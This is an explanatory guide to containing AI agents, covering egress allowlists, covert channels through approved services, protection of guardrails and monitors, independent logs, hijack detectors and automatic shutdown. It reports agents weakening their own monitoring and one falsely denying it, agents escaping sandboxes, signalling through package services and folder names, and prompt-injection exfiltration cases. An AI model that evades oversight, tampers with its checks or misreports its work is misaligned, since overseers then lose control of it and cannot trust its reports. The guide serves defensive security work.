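*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes an allowlist, or list of approved destinations, for agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. It blocks all incoming and outgoing traffic except the agent's connections to the DNS service, a gateway and the model provider. The rules identify outside services by domain name because their IP addresses change. Behind the gateway, separate tool servers hold the credentials and make any changes, so the agent never connects directly to the important systems. Sandboxes for running code usually have no outside access.

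The shop could go further and send every outgoing connection through its gateway, including those to the model provider. The gateway could then log which agent made each request, where it was going, how much data it carried and whether the rules allowed it.

The firewall has to block every route except the proxy, because some programs ignore the setting that tells them to use it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for the strength of a sandbox's limits. A limit that a program can ignore scores 1, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3.

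DNS lookups need their own restriction because they can carry information out even when the firewall blocks every website. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through designated servers. If the gateway looks up names itself, the agent doesn't need DNS.

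A company also needs to test the block. Anthropic ran tests that it wrongly believed were offline, and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta traced incidents to the same kind of mistake. The filter itself may also be faulty. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, that could let agents send data outside the approved network. After each change, the company should try a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox and check that it fails and appears in the log.

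In its January guidance, NVIDIA suggested asking a person to approve each connection that isn't on the list. This could work for the coding agent while a developer is present. Nobody is watching the support agent at night, so its gateway should block such connections.

### How an approved destination can become a channel

An allowlist controls which services an agent can contact, but many services let their users leave messages for one another. OpenAI's package service was meant to let agents download software. In May 2026, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using credentials that OpenAI had given them to download packages. They didn't need to exploit a flaw. After OpenAI restricted requests to the service in early July, agents began putting messages in folder names.

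A public service is riskier because outsiders can post there too, so an attacker could use one approved site both to send the agent instructions and to collect stolen data. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports that researchers got data out of NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox by abusing trusted tools, including GitHub and the package registry npm.

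An approved AI service can also carry an attacker's traffic, as one did for the SesameOp malware. InfoQ describes another case, in which a malicious file caused Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist permitted the upload because it went to the address Cowork needed to reach its model. Blocking Anthropic's domain would have disabled the product, so Anthropic instead added a proxy that accepts only the credential issued for the current session, and an attacker's key no longer works.

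### Restricting what an agent does at an approved destination

| Restriction | Example | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Only the company's own key works with the AI service | Anything that outsiders can read in the company's own account | The gateway may have to decrypt traffic |
| Method | The agent can download packages but not upload them | Instructions in a download, or data in the address of a request | Each service needs its own rules, which may break when it changes |
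| Content | The gateway blocks messages that contain card numbers | Data that the agent has reworded or encoded | Decryption, false alarms and less privacy |
| Volume | The agent can send 1 MB a day | Passwords, keys and slow theft | Large but legitimate transfers fail |

Restricting accounts is usually the best place to start with a service that hosts many companies, because it separates the shop's data from an attacker's. It doesn't help with a public website that accepts posts without a login. The shop could block uploads to such a site or remove it from the list.

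Limits on how much data an agent can send are easy to set up and slow bulk theft. If each of the shop's 50,000 customer records takes up 2 kilobytes, the full list is about 100 MB, and an agent limited to 1 MB a day would need 100 days to send it. But a payment key might be only 100 characters long, so no practical volume limit would stop an agent from leaking it.

Content filters are the least reliable control because an agent can express the same information in many ways. *Environment Steering* (2026) recommends checking the recipient of an email or payment instead. If the trusted task names the recipient and the software blocks all others, private data can't go directly to an attacker, whatever the message contains.

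### The support agent's allowlist

The support agent needs five destinations:

| Destination | Reason | Limits | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail service | To read customers' requests | One mailbox, with no permission to send | Any email may contain planted instructions |
| Customer system | To check the customer's details and order | One customer's record per ticket | The record may include misleading text that the customer wrote |
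| Payment service | To issue refunds | The shop's own account; refunds only to the original card, with a person approving any above $100 | A dishonest customer may get an undeserved refund |
| Staff chat | To report results | The shop's own workspace; plain-text posts to one channel | A false post may mislead employees |
| Model provider | To run the model | The shop's own key; text generation only, with no file storage | The provider receives customer data |

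The mail service has to accept messages from strangers, but the agent can't use it to send data out if it lacks permission to send mail. If the shop later lets the agent answer customers, the harness should set the recipient to the verified address used to open the ticket. A malicious customer could then receive information from that ticket, but the agent couldn't email it to anyone else.

The shop should restrict the agent to the shop's own chat workspace because an attacker can open one with the same provider. The shop should also turn off link previews. Otherwise, the chat provider's servers might fetch a link as soon as the agent posts it, and any data in the web address would leave without passing through the shop's gateway.

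The list leaves out general web access and package registries. Employees can update the agent's software on another machine and then replace the server, so the agent never needs to download anything. This takes some work for each update, but it removes two destinations where outsiders can publish instructions.

The coding agent would find it harder to work without packages. The shop could give it a download-only internal copy of a package registry and have a person approve each new package. That copy would need prompt security updates and its own network restrictions, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in such a service.

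## Protecting guardrails and monitors from the agent

The online shop keeps its refund limit, sandbox rules and list of approved destinations as text in files and settings, and its coding agent routinely edits text files. An agent that can change those files can remove a limit without having to bypass it. Guardrail tampering is a change, made by or through the agent, that weakens or removes a guardrail or monitor. It can happen without an attacker or ill intent, since an agent might delete a check because the check is blocking its task.

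### Where each guardrail is kept

| Location | Example at the shop | Who can change it | Whether the agent can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A sentence forbidding refunds above $100 | Staff who write the instructions | Yes, if the instructions are in a file it can edit |
| Model's training | The model's tendency to refuse to help with fraud | The model's developer | Not while working for the shop |
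| Separate classifier | A model that screens emails for planted instructions | Its vendor, and staff who choose its settings | Not the classifier itself, but possibly the setting that turns it on |
| Harness settings | The list of tools that run without approval | A user or an administrator, depending on the setting | Yes, unless the file belongs to an account the agent can't use |
| Policy engine | The rule that refunds go only to the original card | Staff who maintain the rules | Only if it can edit the rules or the program that installs them |
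| Operating system or network | The sandbox and the firewall | System administrators | Only with administrator rights or through a software flaw |

Harness settings need the closest review because one product may read them from several places. Claude Code users can keep some settings in their own account and others in the project folder, where a coding agent normally has permission to write. Administrators can also supply managed settings, which override both. According to Anthropic, a company can use managed settings to turn off the mode that bypasses permission checks and to make Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects.

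OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session and which Codex restores at the next start. If a company makes its sandbox setting a managed default, a user could therefore override it for a whole session. Administrators can also list the permission profiles that users may choose. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex then denies every other profile, including any that a future version adds.

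A managed policy file gives no protection if the agent can write to it. In *Claude Code*, a developer's notes on a personal set-up, the policy file is a copy owned by the administrator account rather than a link to a file in the developer's folder, because any program running under the developer's account, including the Claude Code agent, could rewrite a linked file.

An organization also has to test whether a setting that restricts the agent works. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warns that Codex's documentation described a way to stop Codex from reading chosen files, but that as of April 2026 it could still read almost anything on the computer.

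### Persuasion, misconfiguration and tampering

Suppose the shop discovers a $900 refund that nobody approved. If the refund limit was only in the support agent's instructions, a customer's email may have led the model to disregard it. If the limit was in the payment system, an employee may have typed 1,000 instead of 100, or the coding agent may have changed the number while updating the payment page.

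Comparing the current settings with an approved copy would reveal the coding agent's change. The email changed no settings, so to detect it the shop would have to look at what the model had read. The comparison might also miss the employee's mistake, because the approved copy could contain the same wrong number, in which case only a test refund would expose the error.

Persuasive text can defeat guardrails that interpret language, namely instructions, training and classifiers. In the tests described earlier, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat many published defences of this kind. The shop should therefore enforce any limit that must not fail with software that checks the action, and use the language-based guardrails to reduce how often the agent attempts something the limit forbids.

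Other adaptive tests support this placement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the study used only three known secrets, which are easier to filter than customer data that an agent could reword. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an adaptive attack that needed fewer resources and found that some still gave protection, especially those built into the system around the model.

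*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, the rule-based system described earlier. Progent reduced the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get past Progent did no better, at 2.6%. The test was small, used a weak model and one attack template, and did not include a stronger automated attack.

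Narisetty and colleagues also cite three long-standing requirements for a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks access requests against a policy. Every access must go through it, nothing it controls can tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. A policy engine outside the model can meet all three, but only if the company also protects the engine's rules and leaves no route around it.

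### OpenAI's October 2026 cases

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two agents doing routine coding work had weakened the company's safety monitoring and that one of them had wrongly denied doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that OpenAI has since given Auto-Review specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-Review is a model that reviews Codex's planned actions, and OpenAI requires it for all internal use of Codex. The company also plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that its monitoring is adequate, for each category of work, and to automatically terminate work without a valid one. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* adds that OpenAI had not previously required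 this monitoring for weaker models equivalent to GPT-6 Luna.

The second remedy looks more robust. Auto-Review is a language model, so an agent's explanation might persuade it, whereas an automatic check blocks any job without an approved safety case, whatever explanation the agent gives. But the check still depends on the judgment of the people who approve the safety cases.

OpenAI acknowledges it has no "satisfying explanation" for the agents' behaviour. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it. To find out, the company plans to run paired evaluations, restart agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity.

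The shop can act before it has the answer, because a file the agent can't write to is safe from both misunderstandings and deliberate attempts to change it. The false denial affects the shop more directly, because it means the shop can't verify that a monitor is running by asking the agent.

### Removing write access and reviewing changes

The coding agent should run under its own account, with no permission to write to its settings, its monitor or its logs. Other accounts should own those files, preferably on other computers. This stops the agent from editing the files directly, whatever the reason, but it doesn't stop a trusted program from editing them on the agent's behalf, as when an administrator runs an installation script that the agent wrote.

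Letting an agent read about its guardrails is a smaller concern than letting it change them. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's internal coding agents can read documentation about their own safeguards. A firewall rule should hold even when the agent has read exactly what the rule blocks, though hiding such documents might slow a hijacked agent down.

OpenAI built Control Room, a service that can cut off its own research jobs from the model. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models because the code for individual research jobs changes too often to hold critical protections. Each request for model output carries a job number, and the software refuses the request if Control Room has terminated that job, so the cutoff doesn't depend on the job's own code. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points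 out that the underlying process may keep running without the model, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results.

A person should review each change to a guardrail before it takes effect. The review should cover the monitor itself, the list of people who receive alerts, and the automated tests that check for the monitor. Review catches plainly wrong changes and creates a record of who approved them, but it misses changes whose effect isn't visible in the text, such as a software update that gives an old setting a new meaning. People grow careless when they get many review requests, so the shop should keep them rare.

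### Monitoring everything the agent starts

An agent can start sub-agents, scheduled jobs and new servers. OpenAI found that its monitoring requirements did not reliably extend to the work its agents launched, even when the agents themselves were still monitored. In a test OpenAI described in July 2026, a new monitor missed a model starting a second coding session in a less restricted mode than it needed. OpenAI judged that case low-severity.

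The shop should attach the monitor through the software that starts programs, so that the agent can't choose whether it is monitored. If the coding agent asks for a new container, for example, the server creates it with logging on and refuses any request for a container without logging. This guards against both forgotten monitoring and deliberate removal. It doesn't cover anything the agent starts elsewhere, such as on an outside cloud service. Only egress control can prevent that. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room.

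People can also leave gaps in monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and training of its leading models, which it considered the riskiest work. It later acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the cybersecurity evaluations where the July intrusion into Hugging Face began. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

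A company that relies on its model provider's monitor should check which requests the monitor covers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the service reviews requests made through the Responses interface but not those made through Chat Completions. For some Responses requests, it can send alerts but can't stop the conversation. A developer or coding agent could therefore lose the monitoring by switching interfaces, without altering the monitor.

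### Keeping logs the agent can't write

The most reliable record of a refund comes from the payment service, which logs what it receives. The network gateway can also log each connection. Neither log depends on the agent's account of its work, so together they expose false reports and missing entries. The shop should store both logs where the agent's credentials don't allow it to alter or delete them.

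Such logs record that a payment happened but often not why. OpenAI (2026) therefore combines ordinary security logs with Codex's own records of prompts, approvals and tool results. Its example sends those records to a collector on the same computer as Codex, so a company that copies it should forward them to another machine immediately. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other outside evidence, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes. This comparison still misses anything that happened on a system without a log.

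### Noticing when a monitor fails

A monitor may be silent because nothing is wrong or because it has stopped working. To tell the difference, the shop can have the monitor send a short message every minute to a separate system, which alerts an employee if three minutes pass without one. This detects when the monitor has crashed, lost its connection or been removed.

It does not detect when a running monitor receives only part of the traffic. The shop can find this by comparing request counts. If the gateway forwarded 400 model requests in an hour and the monitor received 250, 150 went unmonitored.

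The shop also has to decide what the agent does in the meantime. Control Room "fails closed", meaning OpenAI's systems refuse all model requests if the service is unavailable. That suits the shop's coding agent, which can wait an hour. The support agent could keep reading orders while staff handle refunds.

Scheduled test events check whether the monitor recognises a problem and whether anyone responds. For example, a program inside the coding agent's sandbox could try once a day to contact a forbidden address that the shop owns. The test passes only if the attempt fails and an alert reaches the person on duty. With daily tests, a monitor that has stopped working completely should go unnoticed for about a day at most.

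Partial failures take longer to find. If a monitor misses 10% of events at random, the shop would need 22 tests to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one miss.

At least some tests should continue until the agent stops, because a test that ends when the alert arrives can pass even if the automatic shutdown fails. During the September incident in which an OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot, the monitor raised an alert and a reviewer acknowledged it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, and that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

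Recorded incidents make more realistic tests. When OpenAI replayed the July intrusion with its improved monitors, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this replay itself and already knew what had happened. Replays and scheduled events reveal little about how monitors handle unfamiliar behaviour, so OpenAI also sends a more thorough reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its first filter clears.

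### When the agent's job includes editing configuration

Denying write access won't work for every file the coding agent uses, because the agent has to adjust the website's image sizes, page timeouts and logging. Some of these settings may be in the same file as the refund limit, so a file's name isn't enough to determine which edits are safe.

The shop should first move the guardrails out of the agent's files. The payment service can hold the refund limit, and the monitor's settings can go in a separate repository that the agent can read but not change. If a file has to contain both guardrails and settings the agent may change, a program outside the sandbox can compare the configuration before and after each proposed edit. It would apply edits to settings on an approved list and hold all others for a person to review.

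| Proposed edit | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the size of product images | Apply | No guardrail or monitor uses this setting |
| Record only errors, to save disk space | Hold | The monitor may need the entries that would disappear |
| Rename a field in the log | Hold | The monitor may look for the old name |
| Raise the refund limit in the test system | Apply, if the test system can't make real payments | The live limit stays the same |

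An edit that reduces logging is the hardest of these to judge, because the same text could be sensible maintenance or could hide activity from the monitor. A person who knows what the monitor reads has to decide, so some harmless edits will wait. The delay is tolerable if the agent makes 40 configuration edits a week and three affect logging or permissions. If 30 do, the organization should separate its files better before asking anyone to review the edits.

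The agent could also weaken a guardrail without editing its configuration, for example by rewriting the website so it no longer calls the refund check. Comparing settings would not reveal this change. Enforcing the refund limit in the payment service prevents this, and a test refund after each release would show whether the limit still works.

### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor could run these checks on the coding agent in a test environment set up like the real one, and repeat them after each change to the harness, the monitor or the agent's permissions.

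| Check | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Using the agent's account, try to change its settings, policy rules, monitor and stored logs | Every attempt fails and appears in a log |
| List every person, program and credential that can change a guardrail | None belongs to the agent or runs instructions that it can edit without review |
| Compare the settings in use with the approved copy | They match, and a named person approved the copy |
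| Submit a harmless edit to a protected setting through the agent's usual route | The system holds it until a person decides |
| Have the agent start a sub-agent, a scheduled job and a container | The monitor shows all three without anyone adding them |
| Compare an hour of requests at the gateway with those the monitor received | The counts match, or staff can explain the difference |
| Choose ten actions from the receiving systems' logs and look for them in the agent's reports, then do the reverse | Each action appears in both |
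| Switch off the monitor | An alert reaches the person on duty, and the agent stops if the shop's rules require it |
| Trigger a forbidden but harmless action without warning the staff | The alert arrives on time, someone responds and the agent stops |

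## Detecting abnormal behaviour and stopping the agent

A well-protected monitor is useful only if it receives the right records and can distinguish an attack from ordinary work. At the online shop, a fraudulent $40 refund and an honest one use the same tool, credential and payment service. They differ in what led to the refund, so the shop has to record that as well as the payment.

### What to record

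| Record | Example for the support agent | What writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their origin | The email's identifier, sender and arrival time | Mail service and harness |
| Tool calls | A refund request, with its order number, amount and result | Harness, with a separate entry from the payment service |
| Refusals | A $500 refund that the rules did not allow | Policy engine |
| Identity and access tokens | Which credential the agent used, when and from which machine | Login service |
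| Network destinations | Each connection and DNS lookup, including blocked ones | Gateway |
| Changes to memory | The old text, the new text and the email that prompted the change | Memory store |

The agent should not have permission to write to these records directly. The model's explanation of a refund is also worth keeping, but it doesn't prove what happened.

Several refusals in one ticket may be the earliest sign that the agent has been hijacked. They are easy to overlook because the payment service has no record of a refused refund. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US guidance from October 2026 also calls for keeping records of rejected tool calls.

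Every log entry should carry the ticket number. A gateway entry might show only that the agent contacted the payment service at 2:14 a.m., but with the ticket number, staff can find the email that came before it and every other action in the same ticket. Elastic describes a July 2026 case on a Mac where a developer used Claude Code. Separate alerts about a suspicious domain and odd program behaviour looked like noise until investigators linked them to the same coding agent and connected them into a single sequence of events.

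Companies that run agents in the cloud may already collect some of these records. AWS says its GuardDuty service searches logs of account activity, network traffic and DNS lookups for signs such as requests from an unexpected region or an unusual combination of services. Those logs won't show which customer's email the model had just read, so the harness still has to record that.

### Why familiar warning signs fit agents badly

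Many detection rules look for techniques that only attackers used to need. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines one week of Windows data from June 2026, in which AI coding agents triggered such rules on customers' machines. Measured by number of machines, 56% of hits on blocking rules involved access to stored credentials. Among rules that only record activity, 34% of hits fell under command and control.

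In one case, OpenAI's Codex was trying to install Python from the official Python website. When Sophos's software blocked the Windows tool Codex had chosen, Codex tried variations and then switched to another tool. Sophos notes that changing tactics like this used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script.

Sophos doesn't recommend switching all these rules off. Decrypting saved browser passwords is risky whether a person or an agent does it, so a rule against it should stay. Sophos also calls its data a first look, and a week of alerts can't show how often agents cause them over a longer period. But a command-and-control alert on a computer where a coding agent works is now weaker evidence of an intrusion.

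Systems that model human users might flag an account that works all night, makes hundreds of requests an hour or starts many programs at once, but an agent may do all of these every day. According to AWS's *Agentic security*, the same prompt can produce an acceptable response once and a violation the next time. An agent's past behaviour is therefore a less reliable guide to its future behaviour than an ordinary program's is.

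*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find agents that employees have installed without approval, explains why watching behaviour more closely may not help. It defines a "behavioural twin" as a program that does the same things as an agent but communicates with a service unrelated to AI. A detector that considers only behaviour must classify both programs the same way, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about its twin.

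The test used 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads on one workstation. Two rules based on running programs and network connections flagged every harmless workload. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of them and found every agent in most of its runs. It had blind spots, though, and detected an intermittently running agent in about one scan out of three.

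To detect a hijacking, the shop needs to know whether the customer's request justified the support agent's action. Identifying the service the agent contacted doesn't help, because the hijacked agent contacts the same payment service as before.

### Four ways to detect a hijacked agent, and decoys

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it catches. Its false alarm rate is the share of normal activity it flags by mistake. Making a detector more sensitive usually raises both.

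Fixed rules can check whether an agent's actions fit its task. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a model read the user's request and the list of available tools, then plan which tools the task needed, in what order and with what values. Ordinary code checked every call against this plan. The model wrote the plan before the agent read any outside content, so planted instructions could not add anything to it.

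Shavit applied the check to recorded runs of GPT-4o, an older model, on the AgentDojo benchmark. Attack success fell from 45.7% to 3.3%, but the check flagged at least one call in 40% of legitimate tasks. A looser version ignored the order of steps and let the agent read the user's own data freely. It flagged 25% of legitimate tasks and blocked 9%, while 4.3% of attacks reached their harmful step. These results assume that an agent stops when the check blocks a call, but a live agent might find another route. Shavit also ran a live test with GPT-5.2, but the model followed none of the planted instructions in 20 runs, so there were no successful attacks to prevent.

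Very strict rules can block most of the useful work. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of formally verified rules cut the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5% across six kinds of work, but the success rate of legitimate tasks also fell, from 60.2% to 24.3%. A company could use such rules to raise alerts without blocking anything, but it would then have to handle many false alarms.

A statistical baseline might measure how often an agent uses each tool and the time between calls. Shavit compared several baselines with the plan check, setting each to flag 5% of normal calls. The plan check caught 76% of hijacked calls, while the baselines caught 7% to 12%. A few malicious calls in a session of about 50 probably change the averages too little to stand out.

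Baselines did better when a different person took over the session. The best one caught 24% of that person's calls, while the plan check did no better than chance because each new request produced a new plan. The sessions were artificial, with 12 invented users, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, the results suggest the shop should use baselines to look for stolen accounts and task-based rules to detect planted instructions.

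*AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, found that a simple statistical classifier often missed brief attacks. It caught 88% of hijackings that took over the rest of a session, but only 23% of those with a single delayed step and 8% of those with one or two malicious steps among many normal ones. Its false alarm rate was about 10%.

A sequence model learns from the order of an agent's calls. It might learn, for example, that a refund normally follows an order lookup. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) compares a sequence model with a statistical classifier on the AgentDrift sessions. It also tests a second language model as a reviewer, using the prompt from AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. The reviewer sees the user's request and the agent's actions, and decides whether the latest action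 serves a goal the user didn't set. It doesn't see the content the agent has read, which makes it harder for planted instructions to influence it.

Decoys are a simpler alternative. *AgentShield* (2026) gave agents fake tools and credentials that no legitimate task required, and raised an alert when an agent used one. It caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, all with GPT-4o-mini. For the support agent, a decoy might be a tool that is labelled as exporting the whole customer list but only sends an alert.

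| Method | Study | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check against a task plan | Shavit | 76% of hijacked calls | 5% of normal calls |
| Statistical baseline | Shavit | 7% to 12% of hijacked calls | 5% of normal calls |
| Statistical classifier | Abbasi and colleagues | 77% of attacked sessions | 19% of other sessions |
| Sequence model | Abbasi and colleagues | 68% of attacked sessions | 4.5% of other sessions |
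| Second model (Llama 3.3) | Abbasi and colleagues | 85% of attacked sessions | 22% of other sessions |
| Second model (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | Abbasi and colleagues | 87% of attacked sessions | 31% of other sessions |
| Decoys | *AgentShield* | 91% to 100% of successful attacks | None in 485 normal runs |

The studies used different attacks and units, so rates are not directly comparable across studies. Abbasi and colleagues scored each session after it had finished, so their rates measure how well a detector finds an attack when the money may already be gone.

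Abbasi and colleagues also trained two detectors on AgentDrift that read the full text of each session. Both did better than any of the group's detectors in the table. One caught 76% of attacked sessions and flagged no normal ones. The researchers attribute these results to the way AgentDrift's sessions were generated, which gave attacked and normal sessions different wording.

The sequence model had the fewest false alarms of the researchers' four detectors in the table, but it performed badly with new tools. When the researchers hid every tool's name to simulate this, its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Training the model with some names missing kept the rate at 7% or below. The model also relied partly on the length of the text that the agent read, which an attacker can control. Longer planted text reduced its detection rate to zero.

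None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. The second model, which was not trained on AgentDrift, did much better. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 4% of normal ones. Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, so that result may be too favourable.

The shop could use fixed rules to check every call and a second model to review only the calls the rules flag. In Shavit's test of this arrangement, the reviewing model cleared 7 of 28 legitimate calls that the looser rules had flagged, and none of the 226 harmful ones. Each review took about 3.6 seconds, which is acceptable for a few unusual refunds but would slow the agent considerably if every call were reviewed.

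### The first 30 days

Help Net Security reports that guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute recommends that companies record their riskiest agents first and collect at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules. During that time, those agents run with untuned detection.

The same guidance suggests measuring exposure in "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness remains exploitable before controls contain it. Thirty days is 43,200 minutes. Decoys, refund limits and refusing tool calls by default all give protection during this period because they don't need a baseline.

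The shop can further reduce its exposure by limiting what the agent can do while the shop collects the data. For the first month, the support agent could look up orders and propose refunds, and employees could issue them. The logs would still show which tools the agent tried to use and how often, but a hijacked agent could not pay out money unless an employee issued the refund.

A baseline built from one month of data may not represent the rest of the year. If the shop collects its data in November, a surge of returns in January could look like an attack. If someone has already hijacked the agent, the baseline will include the attacker's activity as normal behaviour. Staff should review a sample of the month's sessions before building the baseline, particularly those with refused calls or changes to memory.

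AWS recommends baselines that adapt as agents change. A baseline that adapts quickly causes fewer false alarms after a new model or tool is added, but an attacker who increases fraudulent refunds slowly might shift it too. The shop could start a new baseline after each approved change and keep fixed limits, such as the $100 maximum for automatic refunds.

Abbasi and colleagues also advise checking a detector's alert threshold on local traffic before trusting its alerts. A company can raise the threshold until the number of alerts is manageable, but this doesn't make the detector better at distinguishing attacks from normal traffic, and it may cause the detector to miss more attacks.

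### Why most alerts may be false

Abbasi and colleagues reviewed 11 evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test samples. Attacks on a deployed agent are probably much rarer, so an alert would be much less likely to indicate a real attack than it was in the tests.

Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 tool calls a day, of which 20 are hostile. A detector with a 95% detection rate catches 19 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 199,980 calls, it produces about 2,000 false alerts, so fewer than 1% of its alerts point to hostile calls.

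In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add one true alert a day, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 1,980 false ones.

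| | 1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 19 | 19 |
| False alerts a day | About 2,000 | About 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 49% |
| Time to check them all, at five minutes each | 168 hours | 3.3 hours |

The company would need 21 people working eight-hour days to check the alerts at the higher rate, but one person could check them in a morning at the lower rate.

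These figures are illustrative, and real volumes vary widely. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites research by the security company BeyondTrust in which coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, or roughly 46,000 a day. It also cites an AI laboratory's disclosure of six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, about one in 23,500. The evaluations tested AI models, so they don't measure how often anyone attacks a company's agent, but they suggest that serious incidents can be rarer than the one in 10,000 assumed here.

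Most alerts would still be false even if attacks were much more common. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of the statistical classifier's alerts and 24% of the sequence model's would be real. For the reviewer using Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

Narrower permissions can make abnormal behaviour easier to detect by making an agent's normal behaviour more regular. If the support agent can do only four things, always for the customer who wrote in, any attempt to open another customer's record is a clear sign of trouble. But if it can use all 12 of its tools on every record, the same attempt might be part of an ordinary investigation, so the attempt alone isn't enough to identify a problem. The coding agent's work is more varied, so its alerts will probably still include more false alarms.

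The hundredfold reduction in false alarms in the example is an assumption, and the effect of narrower permissions will differ between agents. Establishing a rate below 0.01% would also take about 30,000 normal calls without a false alarm, because with no false alarms in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is roughly 3/*n*. By the same rule, *AgentShield*'s 485 normal runs without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6% per run.

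Grouping alerts by ticket also reduces the work. Twenty hostile calls might come from only three malicious emails, and staff can stop each attack after seeing one of its calls. A ticket in which the agent tried an unfamiliar tool, was refused twice and then changed its memory deserves attention before one with a single unusual lookup.

### When to stop the agent automatically

An agent can do a lot of damage while someone reads an alert, but automatic shutdown interrupts legitimate work at every false alarm. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, that would happen about 2,000 times a day.

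Automatic stops are worth their cost to the shop only if they prevent more damage than the false stops cost. If each false stop costs $5 in staff time, and there are about 2,000 false stops for every 19 real ones, each real stop has to prevent about $526 of damage to break even. The support agent can't refund more than $100 without approval, so automatic stops based on this detector would probably lose money. With 20 false stops for every 19 real ones, the break-even point falls to about $5.

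Automatic stops might be worth using even with the noisier detector if the agent could delete the customer database. Pausing the coding agent also doesn't inconvenience customers, so false stops do less harm.

AWS recommends a tiered response, with automatic containment for some behaviour and human judgement for the rest. The shop could divide its responses like this:

| Sign | Immediate response | What a person decides |
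|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a decoy credential | Stop the agent and revoke all its credentials | Whether and when to restart it |
| The agent issues ten refunds in an hour | Suspend refunds but allow order lookups | Whether there is an innocent cause, such as a faulty batch of kettles |
| One ticket receives several refusals | Freeze that ticket | Whether to resume it or investigate further |
| A session differs from the baseline | Send it to a second model, then to an employee if it still looks suspicious | Whether to stop the agent |

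Each automatic stop should affect as little as possible. If one strange email could shut down the whole support agent, anyone could disrupt customer service by sending such emails repeatedly. Freezing only the affected ticket avoids this. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that companies may suspend too many systems if they can't see how far an incident has spread.

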